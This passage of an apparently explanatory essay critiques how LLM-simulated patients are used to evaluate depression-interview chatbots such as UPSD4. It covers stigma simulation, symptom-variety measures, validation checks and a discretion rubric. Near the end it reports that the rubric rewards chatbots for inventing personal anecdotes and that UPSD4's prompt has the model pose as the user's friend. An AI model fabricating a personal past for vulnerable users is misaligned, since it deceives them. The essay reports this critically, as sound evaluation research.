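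A Google DeepMind experiment gives some idea of how much a simulator of this kind can inflate a result. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot by having it interview simulated patients who disclosed key facts only after it built rapport and asked well-aimed questions. They then compared it with the untrained version on 60 scenarios, using both the simulator and psychiatrists to play the patients. The same automated grader scored both sets of interviews on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained chatbot's advantage was 0.34 points with the simulator and 0.21 with the psychiatrists.

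The psychiatrists were also told to withhold facts, but they judged for themselves whether the chatbot had done enough to be told them. The larger gain with simulated patients may come from how the simulator applies the rule, or from the chatbot having learned that simulator's habits in training. The experiment doesn't show whether real patients follow such a rule, because the psychiatrists were instructed to follow one.

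UPSD4's rule also depends on whom the patient believes it is talking to. In the prompt, that is a psychologist, although the system under test is a chatbot. Some people are more open with a machine. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental disorders who use chatbots, one participant had deliberately withheld information from a therapist and talked to ChatGPT instead. Another felt stupid typing certain thoughts but decided it didn't matter because "it's just AI". Because the participants had already chosen to use chatbots, they may be unusually comfortable with them. Still, a simulated patient that believes it is talking to a psychologist could be more guarded than many chatbot users.

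### The case for Cao and colleagues' design

Many people are reluctant to talk about depression, and a test without that reluctance would miss an important part of the interviewer's job. Moyer (2011), in *Many patients hide depression from primary care doctors*, reported a survey in which 43% of adults gave at least one reason for not telling a doctor about depression. The reasons included fear of being considered a psychiatric patient and fear of becoming too emotional during the visit. The underlying study, *Suffering in Silence*, asked the general population, including people who had never been depressed, about perceived barriers. The 43% is therefore the share of adults who saw something that might keep them from telling a doctor, and the share who have actually hidden depression could be quite different.

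*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that patient simulators are usually cooperative and truthful. Cao and colleagues tested chatbots early on with simulated patients who refuse, and the need for such patients has since become more widely recognized. Schmidgall and colleagues asked a panel of clinicians to agree on 21 safety risks for medical chatbots, one of which is that patients conceal information because of stigma.

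With-stigma patients also make the test better at separating good interviewers from poor ones. Diagnosis rates hardly differed between interviewers when the patients cooperated fully, but they differed greatly once stigma was added.

These are good reasons to include reluctant patients in a first test, since a chatbot that can't handle even this scripted reluctance probably isn't ready for real patients. Showing that UPSD4 helps people disclose, however, requires evidence from real people.

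### SSR: training a patient on examples of stigma

A simulated patient with stigma would be more convincing if its reluctance were based on examples of how patients talk. Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026), whose group built the earlier D4 chatbot with a memory of past cases, tried this in *SSR* in June. They had GPT-5 search four collections of conversations for replies that expressed self-stigma and sort them into five types: avoidance, denial, self-blame, defensiveness, and concern about what others will think. A reply counted only if the preceding conversation supported that reading.

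For each of these replies, another OpenAI model wrote an inner monologue, private thoughts that could have led to the reply. The monologues follow a theory by the psychologist Patrick Corrigan, in which a person becomes aware of a stereotype, agrees with it, applies it to themselves and is harmed by it. For instance, before saying "I've been feeling down", the patient thinks that everyone calls depressed people weak, that this might be true, and that the patient is probably weak too.

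Lan and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write the monologue first and then the reply. They included an equal number of neutral conversations so that the models would learn when not to express stigma.

To measure whether they had learned this, Lan and colleagues defined a score called contextual stigma F1. It uses two sets of conversations, one with contexts that should bring out stigma and one with neutral contexts. Four counts go into it:

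- TP is the number of stigma contexts in which the patient expresses stigma.
- FN is the number of stigma contexts in which it does not.
- FP is the number of neutral contexts in which it expresses stigma.
- TN is the number of neutral contexts in which it does not.

The score is the average of two parts:

F1₊ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1₋ = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Suppose a patient expresses stigma in six of ten stigma contexts and three of ten neutral ones. Then TP is 6, FN is 4, FP is 3 and TN is 7. F1₊ is 12/19, or 63%, and F1₋ is 14/21, or 67%, so the score, their average, is 65%. A patient that always expressed stigma would have an F1₊ of 67% but an F1₋ of zero, for a score of 33%. A patient that tossed a coin each time would average about 50% if the two sets of contexts were the same size.

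Patients with UPSD4-style prompts scored about 52% on GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B and about 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. The trained patients scored higher, with 57% on Qwen3-8B and 59% on Llama-3.1-8B, but even the best score was not far above the 50% expected by chance.

If the stigma and neutral sets were equally large, the published figures imply that GPT-5.1 with the UPSD4-style prompt expressed stigma in about 46% of stigma contexts and 41% of neutral ones, compared with about 47% and 27% for the trained Llama patient. The average score doesn't show that training mainly made the patient less likely to express stigma when it shouldn't, and made little difference in stigma contexts.

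This is a problem for UPSD4's with-stigma patient, whose reluctance is supposed to depend on the question. The score may be poor partly because the UPSD4 prompt describes a person with high stigma at all times, while not all the conversations were interviews about depression. The comparison also favours SSR somewhat, because SSR learned stigma from examples chosen by GPT-5, which also judged the results. Eleven volunteers with a background in psychology checked 1,783 of the patients' turns for the presence of stigma, and their agreement was about 81%, but nobody checked the five types in the same way.

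SSR's lead was smaller in human ratings. Three raters with graduate training in mental health or psychiatry scored conversations on a nine-point scale without knowing which system had produced them. In stigma contexts, they rated the level of stigma at 6.32 for the reference conversations, 4.20 for UPSD4-style patients and 4.17 for SSR. From neutral to stigma contexts, the rating rose by 1.33 points for SSR, 0.94 for UPSD4-style patients and 2.93 for the reference conversations.

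Lan and colleagues also gave their trained models a questionnaire that does measure self-stigma, and the Llama version scored in the moderate to severe range. But the raters saw no more stigma in SSR's conversations than in those of UPSD4-style patients. A high questionnaire score evidently doesn't guarantee that a simulated patient will talk accordingly, and UPSD4's check relied on such a score.

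### Refusals are easier to notice than denials

UPSD4-style patients were fairly good at avoidance, with an F1 score of 52.5% for matching the replies that GPT-5 had labelled as avoidance. They scored zero for denial because they never produced one where the reference patient had. The trained patients scored 26% on Llama and 41% on Qwen.

This matters for diagnosis because refusals and denials mislead an interviewer in different ways. A patient who refuses by saying "I'd rather not talk about that" has revealed which topic is sensitive, and UPSD4 leaves the symptom open and can return to it, as a human clinician would. With a denial such as "I'm just a little tired", the patient may sound cooperative, and UPSD4 may permanently record the symptom as absent.

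Refusals therefore lower the diagnosis rate, whereas successful denials leave it high but make the diagnoses wrong. A test whose patients mostly refuse will miss the second problem, which may be more dangerous because neither the chatbot nor the person reading its report has any sign of the error.

The reference replies are an imperfect standard. They come from real therapy sessions and online counselling, but also from D4's acted consultations, so a model that copies them learns partly how actors imagine shame. Therapy clients have already decided to seek help, so they may hide less than people who avoid it, or hide different things.

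### Testing stigma, severity and refusal separately

A better test would keep the patient's illness fixed and change one part of its reluctance at a time. *PsyInterviewee* keeps the illness fixed by giving each patient a protected list of clinical facts that the conversation cannot alter. Anything missing from the list counts as unknown, so the patient neither invents a symptom nor firmly denies one. The system stores guardedness and sensitivity to particular topics separately, and these affect only what the patient reveals and how. When the developers removed the protection, a model judge's score for sticking to the profile fell from 3.57 to 1.55 out of 5, which suggests that a patient with changeable behaviour needs similar protection.

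Applying this to UPSD4 would mean deleting the line about severe states and the permission to admit problems outside the profile. Severity would then vary only with the profile. Testers could use the same profiles, from no depression to severe depression, for every kind of patient.

They could then vary the stigma profile and the instruction to withhold information independently. Some patients would hold negative beliefs about depression without being told to hide anything, and others would be told to hide things without holding those beliefs. If a tactful chatbot does better only with patients who have the instruction, its advantage comes from the instruction and the stigma profile adds nothing.

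The rule itself should also take several forms, including some that don't favour indirect questions:

| How the patient withholds | What the interviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| It answers everything | Ask about every symptom |
| It refuses blunt questions, as in UPSD4 | Find gentler wording |
| It refuses certain topics however the question is phrased | Accept the refusal and report the topic as unresolved |
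| It denies a symptom at first but admits it when asked again | Notice that the answers don't fit together and return to the topic |
| It misses hints and answers only plain questions | Ask directly |

A chatbot that does well with all five is probably a good interviewer, but one that does well only with the second has adapted to one theory of how ashamed people behave.

Testers can also isolate the effect of wording by using branching interviews, as in *PsyInterviewee*. Each simulated patient there had a warm-up conversation, after which the interview split into neutral, comforting and pressuring versions that covered the same clinical topics. For UPSD4, testers could pause an interview just before the question about suicide, ask it directly in one branch and indirectly in another, and compare what the patient reveals in each branch with its profile.

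The main test would take 1,320 conversations per chatbot, one for each combination of D4's 132 test profiles, two belief settings and five withholding settings. Sabour and colleagues reported $0.05 to $0.15 a session for simulators on a commercial model, so the test would cost roughly $70 to $200 per chatbot at that rate.

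## Checking simulated patients against real ones

The results of the 1,320 conversations apply to people with depression only if the simulated patients resemble them. Researchers usually check this by asking clinicians whether the simulated patients seem realistic, as PSYCHE and TalkDep did. This is a sensible first check, but it can miss a serious problem.

If a simulator gives every patient all nine symptoms on UPSD4's list, each at a moderate level, a psychiatrist who reads one transcript will probably find it believable, since some people with depression do have all nine. But the psychiatrist would be very surprised if every patient in a real clinic had them all. Reading more transcripts helps reveal this problem only if the reader compares them with each other or with data on real patients.

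It is therefore worth running four separate checks, because a simulator can pass one and fail the others:

| Check | What the tester compares | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | One transcript with a clinician's experience | The patients may all be alike |
| Consistency | One patient's answers across turns and repeated conversations | The patient may be too ill every time |
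| Variety | Different patients of the same severity | The differences may be random |
| Symptom patterns | The symptoms that simulated and real patients have, and which ones occur together | The patients may still talk unlike real people |

### A believable patient in an unlikely population

Most of the evidence on the last two checks comes from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about the past two weeks. Its nine items are close to UPSD4's nine symptoms, and each item is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total ranges from 0 to 27, where 5–9 is mild depression, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe. The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the item on suicidal thoughts.

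In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive language models fill in the PHQ-8 as 120 kinds of people, who differed in race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The models had to answer as such a person statistically would. With repeats, this produced 28,800 completed questionnaires.

Individually, the sheets looked sound. Keough applied a rule based on DSM-5 that anyone with a total of 10 or more should have depressed mood or loss of interest on more than half the days. Of the 9,590 sheets with such totals, 97.3% followed the rule. The rule is lenient, because about 90% would have followed it even if each answer had been drawn from the models' usual answers to that item, independently of the other answers. No clinician reviewed the cases, so this is a weaker test of plausibility than PSYCHE's.

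Taken together, the scores on the sheets were quite unlike those of American adults. The average total was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with national survey data. About 18% of the simulated adults scored 10 or more, against 7.5% of real ones. Yet none of the 14,400 sheets in this comparison reached 20, though about one real adult in 170 scores that high. A chatbot test using these patients would therefore include too many people with some depression and none with severe depression.

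Some racial and ethnic differences also disappeared in the simulation. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. The simulated groups showed no clear difference in either case. Someone using these patients to study racial disparities in depression could wrongly conclude that none exist.

The size of the overestimate is uncertain. Most survey respondents answered an interviewer in person, and people tend to admit more on a self-completed form. When Keough used a recent survey in which people answered by computer, the smallest gap fell from 2.75 points to 1.83. The prompt also described a screening, and people at screenings are more depressed than the general population. Keough estimates about half the average gap would remain in a comparison with primary-care patients.

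### Patients who agree too easily

A questionnaire doesn't show how a patient behaves in conversation. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chatbots that give mental-health support, compared simulated patients with ten psychologists who played patients from the same kind of profile. Each psychologist talked to a chatbot for 25 minutes. GPT-5 Chat then wrote its own patient replies at 432 points in these conversations, and Pombal and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar these replies were to the psychologists' in content and style.

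The full patient prompt brought GPT-5 Chat's messages closer to the psychologists' than three reduced prompts did. Without instructions on style, its messages were almost ten times as long as the human ones. But the psychologists who worked on the benchmark noticed that the simulated patients shared very openly and consistently accepted the chatbot's suggestions. Humans wrote most of the messages in which a patient did not immediately agree or engage.

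If a simulated patient answers every question, a blunt chatbot will learn as much as a tactful one. Cao and colleagues avoided this by instructing their with-stigma patients to hold back. But when Pombal and colleagues put too many restrictions on their patients, the patients became alike, for instance by never sharing anything or by always writing a single sentence. Patients with too few restrictions became caricatures, such as a 60-year-old lawyer with a traumatic case in his past who always sounded ominous, whereas a real person's manner would vary.

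The psychologists are an imperfect standard because they were acting too. They know what resistance looks like and may have shown it more often than real patients do. Still, psychiatrists made the same complaint about Chen and colleagues' ChatGPT patients in 2023, so newer models had evidently not solved the problem by late 2025.

An agreeable simulated patient may still be good enough for ranking chatbots. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5 as the patient, about 86% of the pairwise rankings among 12 chatbots stayed the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of the two models plays the patient, but real patients might still produce a different ranking, since both models may be too agreeable.

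### Consistency across turns and repeated conversations

A simulated patient who reports sleeping well at turn 3 and lying awake every night at turn 15 is useless for testing a diagnosis. Testers can find such contradictions by asking about the same symptom twice in one conversation and by running the same profile several times.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, tested six language models for both consistency and accuracy. They based their simulated patients on five published cases with known scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6. Each patient's answers hardly varied within or between conversations. But every model overstated the patients' severity, by 0.7 to 1.8 points, and more conversation increased the error. Haase and colleagues conclude that the models can portray severe eating disorders but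 not moderate ones. Testers should therefore compare a patient's answers with its profile as well as with each other.

Keough's patients were much less stable, with two runs of the same prompt giving different severity bands about a third of the time. One likely reason is that Keough's prompts gave only demographic facts and left the severity open, while Haase and colleagues started from full clinical cases. Bands also exaggerate small changes. Keough's paired totals differed by less than two points on average, but two points can move someone from mild to moderate. It is best to report both the change in points and the share of patients who change bands.

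Some change in a patient during a conversation is realistic if it happens at a believable speed. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with people in depression-related conversations. It tested seven language models in each of two simulation frameworks, for a total of 14 simulators, and used another model to label each of the patients' messages. One set of labels recorded whether the patient was stuck on a problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a real change in feeling or understanding.

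Over 40% of the human patients were still stuck on the problem throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients began to move on around turn 3, and by turn 4 many of their messages were positive. At any turn, 30% to 50% of the human patients wrote something emotionally neutral, which simulated patients hardly ever did after the opening. The simulated patients also wrote much longer messages, averaging 64 to 319 words depending on the simulator, compared with 18 for the human patients.

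In a 20-turn diagnostic interview, a patient who cheers up this quickly may describe the symptoms covered last as milder than the ones covered first. A long, articulate answer also gives the interviewer details it would otherwise have to ask for. UPSD4's limits on each reply should help with the length of the answers but not with the quick change in mood.

Twenty mental-health professionals read pairs of excerpts and chose the more realistic patient. Their majority choice matched the PSI-Bench benchmark's ranking of the simulators in about 92% of pairs. The pairs were fairly easy to judge, because the two simulators were always at least four places apart in the ranking. In their comments, the professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished, too self-aware and too quick to propose solutions.

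The human conversations in PSI-Bench were acted or crowdsourced, so they may differ from real therapy. The simulated patients also talked to a language model playing the counsellor, which may have pushed them towards solutions. Hoang and colleagues found the same differences with a second counsellor model, but the simulated patients might have progressed more slowly with a human counsellor.

Larger models do not reliably simulate patients more realistically. In both frameworks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was closer to the human patients than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models write patients who are too coherent and understand themselves too well.

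### Two answer sheets with the same total

A patient can be the right severity and still have an unrealistic set of symptoms. These two PHQ-9 answer sheets both total 18, in the moderately severe band:

| Symptom | Sheet A | Sheet B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Depressed mood | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sleep problems | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Low energy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Appetite problems | 2 | 0 | 2 |
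| Feelings of failure or worthlessness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **8** |

The person on sheet A has every symptom on more than half the days. The person on sheet B has four symptoms nearly every day, but eats normally and has no thoughts of death or self-harm. A clinician would want to know which of these people they were seeing, but the total doesn't show it.

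*The Average Patient* (2026) reports the most thorough comparison of such patterns so far. The researchers told 17 language models, usually in a one-line prompt, to answer as a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. They then compared each model's answers with those of real people from a US survey of 41,714 adults who had exactly the same total scores. Without this matching, a difference in severity could look like a difference in the pattern of symptoms.

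At total scores from 15 to 24, the models gave their patients all of the first eight symptoms in 99% to 100% of responses, compared with 47% to 60% of the matched real respondents. Real people answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The models reached the same totals by giving their patients more symptoms, each at a lower intensity.

To measure variety, the researchers took pairs of answer sheets with the same total and added up the differences between their answers, as in the last column above. Pairs from real people differed by about 7 to 8 points on average, while pairs from the same model differed by 0.8 to 2.4, depending on the model.

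The researchers repeated the comparison with other samples and with questionnaires on anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and other conditions. Where there was enough data to measure variation, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. The models' simulated patients also varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than a sample of 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial, so comparing simulated patients with the general public does not fully explain the result.

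Two of the questionnaires include symptoms that few people would associate with the condition, and the models erred in the other direction by underreporting them. On a scale of physical symptoms, 76% of the matched real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of the simulated ones. The models seem to give patients the typical symptoms of the named condition and leave out the rest.

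Besides varying as much as real patients, simulated patients should have symptoms that tend to occur in the same combinations. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly are slightly more likely to be tired. This link was weaker in all 17 models. Adding random changes to the models' answers until they varied as much as real ones made the combinations even less realistic, so testers can't fix a simulator whose patients are too alike by making its answers more random.

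*The Average Patient* also cites Shen and Han's *The reliability illusion in synthetic patients*, which studied four open-weight models. The models' answers to the PHQ-9 items were highly consistent with one another, but most of the items did not work as they do in real respondents. High internal consistency is normally a good sign in a questionnaire, but in a simulator it may mean that the model gives nearly the same answer to every item.

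Pretending to be ill does not seem to cause this uniformity by itself. In an earlier experiment, 39 healthy students answered a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms as if they had been injured, to get a discount on their tuition. Compared with injured students who had the same total scores, they answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often, while the 17 models, when asked to play an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. The experiment was small and not about depression, but it suggests that human actors may reproduce more of the natural variety in real patients' answers than language models do.

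### The information budget

Why are the simulated patients so similar? Part of the answer is that a model told only "moderate depression" has no information about which symptoms this particular patient should have. Patients can then differ only if the model chooses their answers partly at random. The researchers express this as a limit on the variety a simulator can produce:

H(X) ≤ H(P) + H(X₁ | P) + H(X₂ | P) + … + H(X₉ | P)

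P is the patient profile, X is the whole answer sheet, and X₁ to X₉ are the nine answers. H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. H(X₁ | P) is how unpredictable the first answer is once the profile is known. In words, the variety of the answer sheets cannot exceed the variety of the profiles plus the randomness left in the individual answers.

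If the profile names only one of four severity levels, H(P) is at most two bits. Each PHQ-9 item has four possible answers, so each can add at most two more bits, but the models' answers averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item. Over nine items, that is roughly 2.6 to 6.6 bits, equivalent to 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets. The same calculation for real people with matching totals gives about 1,300 to 12,500 answer sheets.

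The researchers attribute the low randomness to the model answering each item at the level it considers typical of the stated severity. A mildly depressed patient would get a 1 on every item, a moderately depressed one a 2 and a severely depressed one a 3, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. The actual medians were 12, 17 and 25. This tendency also helps explain why the patients were too ill, since a 2 on every item totals 18 and the moderate band ends at 14.

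It follows from the formula that a richer profile can help, but only if the extra information affects the symptoms. The researchers tried several additions with seven of the models, and compared the resulting variety with that of real people:

| What the model received | Variety, as a share of the real figure (median) |
|---|---|
| Severity in one line | 16% |
| Severity, plus a name, age, job and source of stress | 23% |
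| Severity, plus a reminder that people with the same severity differ | 29% |
| TalkDep's personas | 41% |
| A target total, plus five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

Biographies make simulated patients sound different but leave their symptoms much the same, which may be why they improve plausibility far more than variety. Larger models did not reliably produce more varied patients, and none of the 52 combinations of model and settings exceeded 57% of the variety found in real patients. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, produced the least variety on the PHQ-9. Models have improved a lot since then, so testers should measure the one they plan to use rather than assume that a newer model solves the problem.

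UPSD4's profiles include symptom summaries, which probably make its patients more varied than patients with only a severity label. However, the with-stigma prompt refers to severe states, which may reduce some of that variety.

### How uniform patients hide a bad interviewer

The same researchers tested how this affects an evaluation. They built a simple assessment agent that asked nine fixed questions, one for each PHQ-9 symptom, and then used a language model to fill in the questionnaire from the transcript. The agent interviewed two kinds of simulated patients. Some had been told only how severe their depression was. Others had been given a real survey respondent's answers as private background and had to put them into their own words.

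On average, the patients with real answers lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. An agent that recorded every symptom as present would therefore have been right in 81% of cases. The actual agent was right about whether a symptom was present in 96% to 98% of cases, so the test could distinguish between the two.

The simulated patients who knew only their severity seemed to lack at most 0.3% of the symptoms, so a chatbot that always recorded "present" would have been right almost every time. A developer who tested a chatbot only on these patients could not tell whether it was ignoring their answers.

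Simulated patients given only a severity label reported thoughts of death or self-harm in 84% to 100% of questionnaire responses with totals from 15 to 24, compared with 42% of real people in that range. A chatbot could assume that every such patient was suicidal and usually be right, as it could with PSYCHE's depressed patients. This is a serious gap for UPSD4's purpose, because a tactful question about suicide should also get a correct answer from someone who isn't suicidal.

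The agent also rated severity less accurately when the simulated patients were given only a severity level. It placed 20% to 26% of these patients in the correct band, compared with 42% to 61% of the patients given real answers, depending on the model that played them. It rated 99% to 100% of the mild, moderate and moderately severe patients given only a severity level as more severe than their label, so nearly all its correct ratings in that group were of severe patients, who made up a quarter of the total.

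The agent's own errors could have caused the low score. To check this, five graduate students rated 64 of the transcripts without knowing what the patients had been told. They placed 35% of the patients given only a label in the correct band, and 56% of those given real answers. The agent placed 33% and 48% correctly on the same transcripts, so much of the error came from what the patients said. The students had no clinical training, but their ratings agreed closely.

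The labels may also have misled the models. "Mild depression" can mean a PHQ-9 total of 5 to 9, or a diagnosed illness in its mild form, which usually comes with a total of at least 10. Under the second meaning, a simulated patient with a total of 12 is correct and the answer key is wrong. The ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because two models that were told only of a slight effect on daily life still exceeded the mild band in 94% and 98% of responses. Whatever the cause, the chatbot loses points for accurately reporting what the patient said.

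These figures come from one agent with a fixed list of questions. An interviewer that asked how often each symptom occurred might have rated severity better. The published personas also ran without their usual dialogue software. Despite these limitations, the main point about symptoms holds for any interviewer whose patients have every symptom.

### Building patients from real answer sheets

The remedy that worked best was to take each patient's symptoms from a real person's answer sheet. The tester lists each symptom and its frequency in the profile, and the model supplies only the wording. Interviews with different patients who had the same total score then differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 when the profile gave only the severity. This restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original sheets.

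The simulated patients still exaggerated mild symptoms. When the original answer was "several days", the graduate students rated the symptom as more frequent in 75% of cases, and the model in 91%. As a result, the agent placed 34% to 51% of these patients above their correct severity band. Real answer sheets are therefore better for testing whether a chatbot detects which symptoms are absent than whether it can tell mild from moderate depression.

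If real sheets are unavailable, testers can generate artificial ones from a statistical model fitted to survey data. In the study, these were as varied as real sheets and worked almost as well in interviews. But the model treats symptoms as related only through overall severity, so it misses some of the symptom combinations found in real people.

A survey sheet contains no life story or history of the illness, so the tester has to write both, along with any reluctance to talk. The sheet also leaves out whatever the person chose to hide, as do MentalHospital's records.

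### A short checking procedure

Testers can carry out the four checks in an afternoon or two with the PHQ-9 and public survey data:

1. Have clinicians read a sample of transcripts without seeing the profiles, and ask them to write down the symptoms and severity as well as rate the realism.
2. Run each profile at least five times, and ask about two or three symptoms both early and late in the conversation. Compare the answers with each other and with the profile.
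3. Fill in a PHQ-9 from every transcript. At each total, compare the number of absent symptoms and the average difference between patients with the figures for real respondents.
4. Compare which symptoms occur together, again at the same totals.
5. Run the full test with two deliberately bad interviewers, one that records every symptom as present and one that asks everything as bluntly as possible.

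A simulator that fails one of these checks may still be suitable for some purposes. Patients who all have the same symptoms can reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous advice or forgets what it has been told. What rules a simulator out depends on the claim the tester wants to make:

| Purpose of the test | Result that disqualifies the simulator |
|---|---|
| Measuring which symptoms a chatbot recognises | Always recording "present" scores about as well as a careful interview |
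| Measuring whether it names the right severity | Clinicians who read the transcripts place most patients outside the band in their profile |
| Comparing tactful with blunt questions | Patients tell the blunt interviewer everything |
| Showing that a chatbot's support improves a patient's mood | Patients cheer up just as quickly when the chatbot offers no support |
| Estimating how many people a chatbot would flag | The patients' totals are distributed differently from those of the people it will serve |
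| Comparing results across social groups | Known differences between the groups are missing or reversed |

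## Scoring discretion

Of the judge's four scores, discretion has the most to do with shame. Cao and colleagues describe it as a measure of comfort while the chatbot gathers sensitive information. But their judge, GPT-4, sees only a transcript and can't observe comfort, so the rubric mostly describes how the interviewer asks:

| Score | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct questions with little subtlety, which may feel blunt or invasive |
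| 2 | Some indirect questions, but occasional direct ones too |
| 3 | Skilful hints and personal anecdotes instead of direct questions, so that the patient is comfortable |
| 4 | Indirect questions and anecdotes throughout, without pressure on the patient |
| 5 | Exceptional tact on the most sensitive topics, using personal or hypothetical stories that suit the patient |

On a literal reading of the scale, an interviewer who asks even one direct question can't score above 2, however kindly they word it. The judge also gives a single score for the whole conversation, so the score doesn't show whether a blunt question was about appetite or suicide.

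### Four ways to ask a sensitive question

UPSD4 has four questioning skills to choose from when it wants to explore a symptom:

| Skill | How it works | Example, lightly paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Loading question | Builds an assumption or hint into the question | The future is bright, wouldn't you say? |
| Nominative technique | Mentions other people's experience, then asks about the user's | Some people in this situation want everything to stop. How about you? |
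| Forgiving question | Asks openly and without judgement | What has been on your mind about the future lately? |
| Clarification | Returns to something the user said | You mentioned feeling desperate. Could you tell me more? |

Cao and colleagues took the first three from research on surveys about drug use, sex and other sensitive subjects. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded in *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) that misreporting on such subjects is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. People were looking for better ways to ask long before there were surveys. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, mentions church manuals that told priests not to look amazed or revolted during confession.

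The nominative technique was originally quite different from UPSD4's version. Krumpal describes its use in American drug surveys in 1977, 1979 and 1982. Interviewers asked people how many of their close friends had ever used heroin, and how many of each user's other close friends knew about it. The second answer prevents double counting. If *T* other friends know, the report counts as 1/(1 + *T*) of a user. For example, if four friends report the same person and each says that three others know, each report counts as a quarter, and together they add up to one user.

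This method produced higher estimates of heroin use than asking people about themselves, although some of the increase may be error, because many respondents didn't know how many others knew about the use. More importantly, the original technique protects respondents by never asking about their own behaviour. UPSD4 mentions other people but then asks about the user, which removes that protection, so the survey results provide little support for it.

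Clarification is an ordinary part of clinical interviews and can be direct. It would have been a suitable response to the patient's ambiguous answer about giving up.

### What the chatbots scored

UPSD4 scored highest for discretion with both kinds of patient:

| System | With-stigma patients | Non-stigma patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPT | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EmoLLM | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Plain Qwen2 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
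| UPSD4 on Qwen2, without strategies | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| UPSD4 on Qwen2 | 3.26 | 2.82 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4, without strategies | 3.32 | 2.66 |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4 | 3.78 | 3.52 |

With the with-stigma patients, the full system on GPT-4 scored 1.58 points more than plain GPT-4. The reduced version scored 1.12 points more, and the strategies added the other 0.46. On Qwen2, the strategies added only 0.20. They added more with the non-stigma patients, 0.86 points on GPT-4 and 0.42 on Qwen2, which is surprising because they are meant to help people who feel ashamed.

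All eight systems scored at least slightly higher for with-stigma patients. One possible reason is that the chatbots became gentler when a patient was reluctant. Cao and colleagues report that UPSD4 on GPT-4 tended to ask non-stigma patients loading questions and with-stigma patients forgiving ones. But a patient who refuses to discuss a topic also gives the chatbot fewer chances to ask blunt follow-up questions, and the judge may be reacting to the patient's replies as well as the chatbot's questions.

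Discretion scores are therefore comparable only between chatbots that interviewed the same patients. UPSD4 on Qwen2 scored 3.06 without its strategies when the patients had stigma, and 2.82 with its strategies when they didn't. The strategies improved its score with both kinds of patient, but comparing these two figures would suggest that they make the chatbot less tactful. Even when chatbots interview the same patients, the size of an advantage depends on the kind of patient, so a paper that tests only one kind can make a technique look about twice as useful as a paper that tests only the other.

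To check whether the judge is reacting to the simulated patients' replies, testers can delete those replies from the transcripts and have the judge score only the chatbot's messages. If the chatbot still scores higher with the patients simulated with stigma than with those simulated without it, its messages to the two groups probably differed.

A useful measure of discretion should also predict how much patients reveal, but the evidence that this one does is mixed. Among the four versions of UPSD4, the one with the highest discretion score also had the highest diagnosis rate with with-stigma patients, and the one with the lowest score had the lowest rate. The other four systems show almost the opposite pattern. The judge gave CPT the worst possible score for tact, yet CPT reached a diagnosis with 47% of these patients, compared with 39% for plain GPT-4. Eight systems is a small sample, and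 they differ in many ways besides tact, but the results don't support treating a higher discretion score as a sign of more disclosure.

### The rubric matches UPSD4's instructions

The rubric gives high scores for hinting, telling stories and avoiding direct questions. UPSD4's developers told it to use these techniques, but plain GPT-4 had no such instructions, so the rubric favors UPSD4.

The scores show that UPSD4 follows its instructions, which a chatbot can fail to do. But they can't show that indirect questions are better than direct ones, because the rubric gives indirect questions higher scores.

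Personal anecdotes are a separate problem because a chatbot has no personal experiences, so it has to invent any anecdote it tells. UPSD4's prompt encourages this by telling the model to write in the first person and pretend to be the user's friend. A chatbot that refuses to make up a past may lose points for being honest. The highest level also accepts hypothetical stories, so testers could easily fix this by asking for examples of what people go through and deducting points for invented personal experiences.

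Cao and colleagues also asked five people with a background in psychology to compare pairs of conversations. For discretion, these raters preferred UPSD4 on GPT-4 to plain GPT-4 in 90% of the pairs with with-stigma patients, and to the reduced version in 77%. However, the raters were also instructed in writing to reward personal anecdotes and indirect methods. They may well have preferred UPSD4 anyway, but a fair check would leave those techniques out of the instructions and ask which interviewer they would rather talk to.

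### Asking directly about suicide

Cao and colleagues use plain GPT-4's question about suicide as an example of an abrupt style. But before asking about thoughts of self-harm or suicide, GPT-4 acknowledged that everything the patient was dealing with sounded incredibly tough.

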